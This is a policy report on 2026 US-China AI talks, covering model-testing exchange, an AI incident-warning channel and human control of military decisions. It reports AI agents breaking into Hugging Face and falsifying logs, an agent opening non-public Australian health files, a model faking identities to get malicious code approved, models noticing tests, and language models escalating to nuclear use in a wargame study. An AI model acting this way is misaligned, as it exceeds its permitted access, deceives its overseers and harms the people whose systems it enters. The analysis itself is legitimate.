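Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Around the same time, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had formally confirmed a session for the 27th, and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants online and in person. The article names no source for the date. It also says the two sides agreed in September to meet again within the fourth quarter, which is less specific than the November date in both official texts.

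By 4 December neither government appears to have said that the session took place, and no news report of it had surfaced.

If the talks took place, they were probably held in the last week of November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still treated them as upcoming. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next dialogue was set for November, and did not suggest that the summit had counted as one.

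Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that a US-China working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting on the 25th. The ministry had also publicised the September session on AI within days. The most likely explanation for its silence about an AI session on the 27th is therefore that the session was postponed. A quiet meeting remains possible, since officials discussing weaknesses in their own countries' models might prefer no publicity.

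If the session did slip, the new American chip restrictions are an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions broke the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it also extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, describes Beijing as "having some patience". Beijing also let farm talks go ahead, so it does not seem to have been boycotting the Americans. It may have held back only on AI, or the two sides may not have been ready.

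### What Bessent said the talks would cover

The fullest public description of the agenda is Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and he mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that the two countries' interests and approaches would not always match.

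The item on testing is a change from Geneva, where American officials had ruled out technical cooperation before the talks began. However, it reflects only what one side expected. The September texts do not mention testing, and China has not publicly confirmed it as a topic.

### What the two sides could share about testing

Pre-release testing is an attempt to find out, before the public can use a model, what harm it could do. For example, to learn whether a model can break into a company's network, testers build a simulated network, give the model a hacker's tools, get around its tendency to refuse, and record how far it gets over many attempts. Someone then compares the score with a level set in advance and decides whether the model needs more safeguards or should stay unreleased. Two governments could exchange something at each step, but some of it is much riskier to share than the rest.

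The general testing procedure is the safest thing to share. It covers how many attempts a model gets, whether testers remove its safeguards, and how they write up the result. Much of this is already public. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, released its testing software for free in 2024, and a Chinese laboratory can download it. Both governments also need tests that still work when models detect that they are being tested, which they increasingly do.

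The test questions, however, are sensitive. Some test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and anyone who reads them can learn which steps experts think are hardest. A developer who has the questions can also train a model on the answers, so that it passes without being any safer. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model are sensitive too, because those that raise its score on a hacking test also make it better at hacking.

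Thresholds are the capability levels at which a developer adds protections or holds a model back. Sharing them would reveal little, because several American companies already publish theirs, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework with warning levels and red lines in July 2025. A comparison would show whether the two countries mean the same thing by "dangerous". A government might still withhold the exact point at which it would step in, or the classified weapons knowledge used to set a threshold. It might also dislike being reminded of a threshold after one of its companies had crossed it.

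Test results are the most useful information for the two countries to exchange and the hardest to give away. A rival can learn from an unreleased model's score how far ahead its maker is, and a strong hacking score gives some idea of what that country's spies could do with the model. The receiving side also can't check the score, so the sender can pass on whatever looks good. Trump has all but ruled out such sharing. "I'm not looking to open it up", he told reporters in September, according to CBS News. Results for models that anyone can download are less sensitive but can still be awkward. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious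 instructions. The finding was useful to anyone running such agents, but it was also bad publicity for a Chinese competitor.

In a joint exercise, both sides test the same model. The American and British AI institutes did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. That is close to what a full exchange would be, but the two countries are allies that share intelligence. A better precedent for rivals is the joint testing by an international network of national AI institutes, which China has not joined. In its first trial, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a model that Meta had already released on general knowledge and other uncontroversial skills. They learned that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the scores. Later rounds covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and then AI agents.

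Washington and Beijing could copy that first trial without revealing much. Each side would run the same harmless tasks on the same downloadable model, using its own machines, and then they would compare scores. Each would learn a little about how skilled the other's testers are. If the scores differed, the two sides would have to work out why before either could rely on the other's tests. But China's nearest equivalent to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing bodies rather than a single laboratory, so the Americans would first have to establish who does the testing.

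Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, reach a compatible conclusion. They ask whether cooperation in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They find that shared protocols and research on how to verify agreements are among the more suitable areas. The paper analyzes risks rather than documenting successful cooperation, and safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and later made chatbots commercially viable.

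In an older precedent from the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear warheads, but did not share the designs. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that a country can share a simple safety technology this way, but that sharing a complex one takes close collaboration and trust. AI testing has both simple and complex parts. Its procedures can be written down, but skilled testing depends on experience that people mostly gain by working together. A dialogue between rivals can probably convey the written procedures but little of that experience.

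### What scientists and former officials have produced

Unofficial talks have covered the issues in more depth than official ones, which is easier when no participant can commit a government. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's security centre have brought together former officials and military officers to discuss AI in warfare. Their work has included a shared glossary, which matters because negotiators will struggle to reach agreement if they use "human control" to mean different things. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss AI safety.

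The most concrete proposals have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement with five red lines. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. The US and Chinese governments could have used this list as a draft for their official talks.

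There is only weak evidence that the unofficial talks influenced the official ones. According to the Financial Times, officials in Washington and Beijing knew about the 2023 Geneva meetings, but that shows only that they were willing to let the meetings happen. The most likely case of influence is the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, since people in the Brookings-Tsinghua group had been discussing human control of weapons for years beforehand. Neither government has credited the group, though, and officials had their own reasons to want such a statement. The five red lines do not appear in either of the September 2026 texts. Bessent's worry about uncontrollable agents overlaps with them, but OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, which was reason enough for him to worry without the scientists' statement. The unofficial talks have clearly produced a stock of drafts and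 a group of people on both sides who know each other.

### Whether talks without limits are worth having

One argument for the dialogue is that the two governments know little about each other's thinking. They can't negotiate a limit on a danger they define differently, and Bessent's first aim was to agree on what the dangers are. Talks also make it less likely that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials who had already discussed runaway agents with the Americans would have at least one innocent explanation in mind. Neither side gives up much by talking, provided they stick to the safer items on testing.

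The leaders have announced some form of AI dialogue three times, in 2023, in May 2026 and in September 2026, but these announcements have led to only two meetings. Before the September summit, Trump wrote in a post quoted in Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. A dialogue suits a president with that aim because it lets him show concern at a summit without changing anything at home. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but notes that a system for reporting incidents only works after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful model.

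The critics are right about the record, but talks can substitute for action only if that action would otherwise have happened. No limit was under consideration in September, and Trump had rejected slowing down for reasons unrelated to the dialogue. The talks are more likely to do harm within the United States, where an administration can answer calls for regulation by saying that it is already talking to China.

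In a similar case during the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna in 1973 on reducing their armies in Central Europe, partly because the Nixon administration wanted to head off senators who were demanding that American troops come home. The talks went on for more than fifteen years without removing any soldiers. Then Mikhail Gorbachev changed the Soviet position, and in 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that made deep cuts in tanks and artillery, after less than two years of new negotiations. Diplomats who had spent years in Vienna arguing about how to count troops helped the alliances reach agreement that quickly, so the talks had prepared for action even while governments used them to avoid it. The AI dialogue could also prepare for a later agreement, but only if its officials meet, and they may have less time because developers now release new frontier models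 every few months.

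## The channel for warning of AI incidents

The United States and China have each published one sentence about their channel for AI incidents, stating only that they agreed to set it up. Officials at each end would also need to know when to call, whom to call and what to say.

### What the September text leaves open

Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in the preparatory talks the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. If that is still the American position, it leaves a lot to judgement, since each government decides for itself what threatens its security. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion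 or a market crash. Counterintelligence officials would handle the first, cybersecurity teams the second and financial regulators the third, so the definition also affects who should receive the warnings.

Neither government has named an office to run the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes their dialogue as the place where the two countries can notify each other of threats. But a dialogue that meets every few months can't replace a line staffed around the clock. The two governments also promised in September to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, but they have not said which line they would use for an AI incident in a military network.

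The best public indication of how quickly the two sides would warn each other is Bessent's speech of 10 November. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, and neither government has clarified this since.

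The channel is probably not operating yet. In his speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) predicted that the leaders would discuss the details in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the results on television the next day, but The Straits Times reported no comment from him about the channel. By 4 December there was no public sign that it had opened. Bessent and He can reach each other through their staffs, roughly as they could before September.

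### From a company's logs to a foreign government

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the computers of a Chinese port. The company has to notice the intrusion before Beijing can receive a warning. That is hard because a company may run thousands of agents at once, and nobody reads most of what they do. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report of August 2026.

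The developer of an open-weight model may have no logs of its use, because anyone can download and run the model. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a Chinese company could be unable to detect an incident that its model caused.

A company that notices an incident then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. National laws differ on whether companies must report and how quickly. Where reporting isn't required, the company's managers and lawyers decide, and they have good reasons to wait until they are certain. Bessent wants developers to be liable when their agents go rogue, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Liability should make companies more careful, but it also makes an early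 report more expensive unless the law reduces liability for companies that report.

Officials must then judge whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. In the first hours, these staff may know that the agent reached a machine in China but not whether the machine controls something dangerous, such as a crane. They could spend a day finding out, or another agency could object that the warning would reveal how Americans learned of the breach.

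A warning needs to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so the end of the American working day is early morning in Beijing. The recipient also has to be sure the warning is real, now that anyone can use AI to imitate a minister's voice.

The sender needs a reply, even one as short as "received". Without it, an American official cannot tell whether the message went astray, whether Chinese officials are still waiting for permission to answer, or whether they have decided that they are under attack. Most of the useful work would happen in the follow-up, when the Americans confirm that they have stopped the agent and send details that help the port find and repair the damage, and the Chinese report what they see at their end. Either side may withhold details, because describing a security hole also shows others how to exploit it. Triolo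 thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### The Moscow hotline and the nuclear accident rules

Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The line that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963 was a pair of teleprinter links rather than a telephone. The two governments wanted it because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to get through. They used text because it gives leaders time to think and is less likely to be misunderstood than speech, and each side wrote in its own language. Operators at both ends sent test messages around the clock so that they would find any fault before a crisis.

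Such a line proved useful during the Six-Day War. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose without the message. It was credible partly because Johnson sent it while the planes were in the air.

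The US-Soviet hotline left each leader free to decide when to use it. The accidents agreement that the two countries signed in September 1971 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. Both duties would suit AI. Because the duty to notify covers "unexplained" incidents, it applies even if a government does not yet understand what happened. The equivalent of making the weapon harmless would be a duty to shut down the AI agent.

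The Soviet Union had no such duty to warn other countries when the Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. It announced the accident on the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China both belong. Under the convention, a country must immediately notify others that an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must also name a point of contact that is always available and answer requests for more information.

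The convention also lists the information a country must include in a notice, as far as the country knows it at the time. Neither the United States nor China has proposed such a list for AI incidents, but most of the items have an AI counterpart.

| Nuclear notice under the 1986 convention | Possible AI counterpart | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agent entered which systems, and what it did there | Logs may be incomplete or false |
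| Facility or activity involved | The model, its developer and the machines it ran on | May reveal an unreleased model |
| Known or assumed cause, and likely development | Why the agent acted, and whether it is still running | Engineers may need weeks to find the cause |
| Character of the radioactive release | Data or passwords the agent took, and any software it left behind | Tells a rival what is now exposed |
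| Weather and water conditions | Connected networks through which the harm could spread | Often only the victim knows |
| Results of monitoring | Addresses, times and file names for the victim to look for | Shows how the sender detects intrusions |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Stopping the agent, changing passwords, repairing the flaw | Other intruders can use an unrepaired flaw |

The convention has limits that an AI version would probably share. Reporting is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and nobody punishes a country that stays silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident there. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no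 duty to notify. When that duty depends on how serious the effects are, a government that wants to stay silent can usually interpret the threshold in a way that excuses it from reporting.

### Calls that nobody took

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Few of the problems with these lines have come from the equipment.

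On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. For hours the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get anyone to take his calls, though he was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally. Kurt Campbell, then the top Asia official at the White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline with China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

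Two explanations fit these cases. Chinese officials usually can't speak for their government in a crisis until the leadership has settled on a position, and an early call would require them to do so. Chinese officers have also argued that crisis lines encourage American behaviour that they want to stop, because a pilot who knows that a call can defuse an incident may fly closer to the coast. This second explanation applies less to AI accidents, since Chinese companies may also need to send warnings. The first still applies in full, even if He's trade officials run the line instead of the military.

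A partial remedy is to let a duty officer acknowledge any message without commenting on it, which doesn't require a decision from the leadership. Exchanging test messages every day would also help, since officials would already have settled who replies and in what form. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to acquire a "habit of talking" in advance. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure Beijing that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls, and the two men had known each other for years, which is some evidence that such a habit helps.

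### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the date in August, the company took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

If the portal had been Chinese, an incident channel could not have shortened the first delay, because American officials could not have warned Beijing of a breach that OpenAI had not yet discovered. It could have shortened the second, but only if OpenAI had told Washington quickly. In the best case, OpenAI would have discovered the breach on 1 August and told American officials that day, and they would have called Beijing at once. China would have received the warning 40 days sooner, but still more than six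 weeks after the agent opened the files.

The channel would have been more useful if the Chinese had noticed the intrusion first. If the portal's security staff had spotted it in late June and traced it to servers in the United States, their government could have used the channel to send Washington the times and addresses and ask for an explanation, instead of leaving the staff to guess who was behind it. American officials could have passed these details to the companies most likely to be involved, and OpenAI would have had a reason to search its logs in June. Bessent has described the channel as a way to give warnings, but in this case it would have been more useful for asking questions.

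The channel would also have affected how officials interpreted the news. Australia is an American ally, so its officials had little reason to think Washington had ordered the breach. Chinese officials who heard the same story after 84 days would wonder what American intelligence agencies had done with the access in the meantime. An early message from the US government would have reduced that suspicion but not removed it.

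### Accident, crime or attack

A victim who finds an AI agent in a network has at least three possible explanations: the agent went beyond its instructions, a criminal sent it, or a government did. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

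The traces in the victim's network may not settle the question, because the agent uses the same kinds of tools and rented servers in all three cases and can behave much like a human criminal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The model's country of origin is not much of a guide either. Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, but anyone can use a model that is free to download. The best evidence is usually in the records of whoever ran the agent, which would show what instructions it received. A foreign government sees only the records that the other side chooses to send.

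The Chinese balloon incident of 2023 shows why it is hard to believe a rival who says something was an accident. China said the balloon was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. American officials said it carried surveillance equipment, but some of them also came to think the wind had taken it somewhere its operators had not intended. If they were right, the balloon did stray by accident, even though it was equipped for surveillance. An AI agent built for spying could escape its operators in the same way, and its government would then have a reason to leave the agent's embarrassing purpose out of the notice.

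A notice is more believable if it arrives before the victim has found anything, since a guilty government would have little reason to draw attention to itself. Details that the victim can check, such as the minute when the agent logged in, also help. Neither proves what the sender intended, and a government could use a false accident report to cover up an operation that had gone wrong. But it would have to name a company and hand over real traces each time, so the trick would be hard to repeat.

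Countries can still dispute who was responsible for an incident after a warning has been delivered. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a notification link with Moscow, which the two countries had extended to cyber incidents in 2013, to warn Russia against interfering in the US presidential election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any interference.

### Reasons to keep quiet

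A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, new rules and a lower share price. If its government warns a rival, it admits that a leading national company lost control of its product, and it may reveal how good an unreleased model is at hacking. The victim may also prefer silence, because a reply confirms that the intrusion worked. Either government may want to hide from the other which of its ports have weak defences.

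Warning China of an incident is also politically risky in Washington. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He was not objecting to the channel, but an official reluctant to tell Beijing about an American company's mistake could use his words to argue that Beijing should not be told.

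The Soviet Union could not hide the Chernobyl accident for long because the fallout set off detectors in other countries. An AI agent that copies files and leaves may not trigger any alarm, so a government has a better chance of concealing an AI incident. The agreement therefore has to rely more on each side's wish to receive warnings in return. Both countries have that wish because the other's agents could damage their banks, hospitals and power grids, but it is weaker when a government has an incident of its own to report.

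### A short list or a long one

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, according to VOA. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally launches a cyberattack on it. Officials would rarely use a channel limited to such incidents, so they would take each message seriously. The governments would also reveal few secrets and have less to argue about in negotiations. The 1971 agreement also had a narrow scope, covering only events that could start a nuclear war.

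Neither the Australian breach nor the attack on Hugging Face would clearly have qualified under a list limited to serious harm, even though both were warnings that agents could get into systems where they did not belong. Such a list also requires officials to measure the harm before they call, and they are least able to do that in the first hours.

Triolo's likely trigger is much broader: an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would catch problems while they are small, give the people on the line some practice, and leave companies and officials less room to decide that an event didn't count. But minor break-ins will become common as agents do, and an important message could sit unread among hundreds of trivial ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research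 from deliberate attacks that use AI. Deliberate attacks are much harder to include, because the United States and China spy on each other's networks and neither will report its own operations. If the list exempts spying, a government can call an accident an intelligence matter and not report it.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 address a similar choice. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, they must report it within 24 hours. An AI version could always require a call for an agent loose in a power grid or a nuclear command system, and use a few questions to decide whether other incidents need one. The Australian breach would probably have required a call under such a test, since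 it was unusual and had already crossed a border.

The two governments could also separate the people who receive reports from the people who handle crises. Technical staff could routinely exchange reports of incidents on the longer list and refer only a few to more senior officials. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. This looks better than using either list alone, because routine reports would keep the line in use without demanding too much of the presidents' attention. Each government would have to appoint the technical staff and tell the other how to reach them, which neither has publicly done.

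## Human control of nuclear weapons and military decisions

The leaders' meetings have produced two commitments on military AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first, on nuclear weapons, in Lima in November 2024. By Scott Bessent's account, Donald Trump and Xi reached the second, on military operations, in Shenzhen two years later. How much either commitment rules out depends on what counts as a decision and on how much a person has to do to control it.

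### The Lima commitment

According to the White House readout of 16 November 2024, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account contains both points in closely matching words, so there is little doubt that the two sides agreed to them. The agreement is only a shared principle, however, and neither government said what human control requires or who would judge a violation.

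The commitment covers only a leader's decision whether to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, and software separates their signals from noise. Staff officers prepare options, each with its own list of targets, and advisers tell the leader what the enemy is probably doing and how much time is left. AI could do most of the work at each of these steps while the leader still made the decision.

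Of the three omissions, warning is probably the most dangerous. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had most likely detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov could doubt the system because he knew what it was reporting and how crude it was. An officer who received only a confident conclusion that an AI system had drawn from dozens of sources would have less basis for judging it. An American president might have ten minutes or less to decide before the missiles arrived.

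The United States had already made a broader commitment in its 2022 nuclear posture review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and advice. Britain and France made the same promise alongside the United States that year. China did not endorse the final document of a conference in Seoul in September 2024, which used much the same phrase. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower sentence. China never gave the nuclear clause as its reason for not endorsing the Seoul document, but the sequence suggests that the narrower wording made agreement easier.

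The Lima commitment also leaves out conventional attacks on nuclear forces. An AI system could create a crisis through such an attack even if humans still decided how to respond. For example, if it carried out a cyberattack that happened to disable China's missile-warning radars, Chinese leaders might fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

Biden's officials negotiated the commitment, so its standing under Trump is less certain. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it, but they did not repeat it in the AI passages they published in September 2026.

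### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

In his 20 November interview, Bessent described the new understanding in three ways that differ in scope. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". When the interviewer asked how this fitted with the AI race, he replied that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

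Taken literally, the first version would outlaw weapons that both navies rely on. American warships have carried a gun called Phalanx since 1980. In its automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, because the missile may be only seconds away. Chinese warships carry guns that do the same job. The administration also defines "SI" so broadly that a program for reordering tank parts would need human involvement. Bessent probably meant one of the narrower versions.

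The second depends on what counts as "major". Sinking one patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait with a drone would be a small action by the number of weapons used, but it could start a war. The third covers only the launch, so a general could order an offensive and then leave drones to pick their own targets for a week. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who types in coordinates that a machine has chosen.

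No written text settles any of this. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times, reports that the White House did not respond to a request for more detail. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he did not mention the armed forces.

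Xi's published wording is that AI should always remain under human control. "Control" is stronger than "involved", but Xi applied it more broadly, to AI as a whole, and did not specify what it requires of a Chinese officer using a particular weapon.

Beijing has had good opportunities to confirm the military point. At the Chinese defence ministry's monthly briefing on 26 November, a reporter mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit from the American defence secretary. According to the transcript in 光明网's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, said that the two militaries keep up regular dialogue and that China was willing to help carry out the leaders' consensus, but did not mention AI. Another reporter asked about the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Chen said they had reviewed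 a code of conduct for encounters between ships and aircraft and chosen topics for 2027. Chen did not list AI among the subjects.

As of 4 December, no Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account. Officials may not yet have agreed on a sentence that both governments could publish. That is more likely than disagreement over the principle, because China has long said that weapons should stay under human control.

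### One strike on 100 targets

Suppose an AI system plans a strike on 100 targets, including radars, fuel depots and mobile missile launchers that will move in an hour. The one officer in charge could approve the whole operation, approve each target, or hold a veto, in which case the system goes ahead unless the officer objects.

| Arrangement | Decisions in the hour | Time for each | Targets the officer never checks |
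|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole operation | 1 | 60 minutes, or 36 seconds per target | Struck, if the officer approves the plan |
| Approve each target | 100 | 36 seconds | Not struck |
| Veto only | Up to 100 | 36 seconds at most | Struck |

The officer has an average of 36 seconds per target in all three cases, but the arrangements differ in what happens when time runs out. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the officer can finish 40 targets in the hour. Where each target needs approval, the system cannot strike the other 60. Where the officer only holds a veto, the system strikes those 60 although nobody has looked at them. An officer who has to approve the whole operation might treat the 40 as a sample and pass the full list if they look sound. Sampling is a reasonable way to judge the system's overall reliability, but it is likely to miss a single hospital on the list.

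More staff would help, since ten officers would have six minutes for each target, but armies buy these systems partly to save staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps set itself the goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. About 20 people using AI software did work comparable to what some 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

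In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

All three arrangements would satisfy Bessent's third version, because a human takes part in the launch. Only human approval of each target would clearly satisfy his first. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence on human involvement even if one of them gave humans only a veto over its strikes.

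### How people treat machine advice

Even with enough time, an officer has control only if they are willing to overrule the machine when it is wrong, and people often aren't.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had only moments to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot. The operators were formally in charge throughout, but a Pentagon review found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained them to trust the software.

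Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested deference to AI in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Their 558 participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or allies, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave an opinion that was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%, no better than guessing. The participants were students and online volunteers who couldn't look back at the marked pictures. A trained officer with the imagery on screen should do better, though by less with only 36 seconds per target.

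Experience with AI seems to affect how much people over-rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so air defence crews might behave differently, but the results suggest that training could reduce the problem. A sentence about human involvement does not require such training, but an agreement could.

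Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council researcher who backs clear limits on what machines may decide, doubts that governments will act in time. He told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The Lima commitment does not bar AI from advising leaders, so the advice a model would give matters. Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied this experimentally in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. He had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns.

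On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, so a model could bluff. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one than the one the model had chosen.

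At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or chose any other option for giving ground. The most any model did was reduce the level of violence. GPT-5.2 tended to hold back in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real leaders in a nuclear crisis would face one too.

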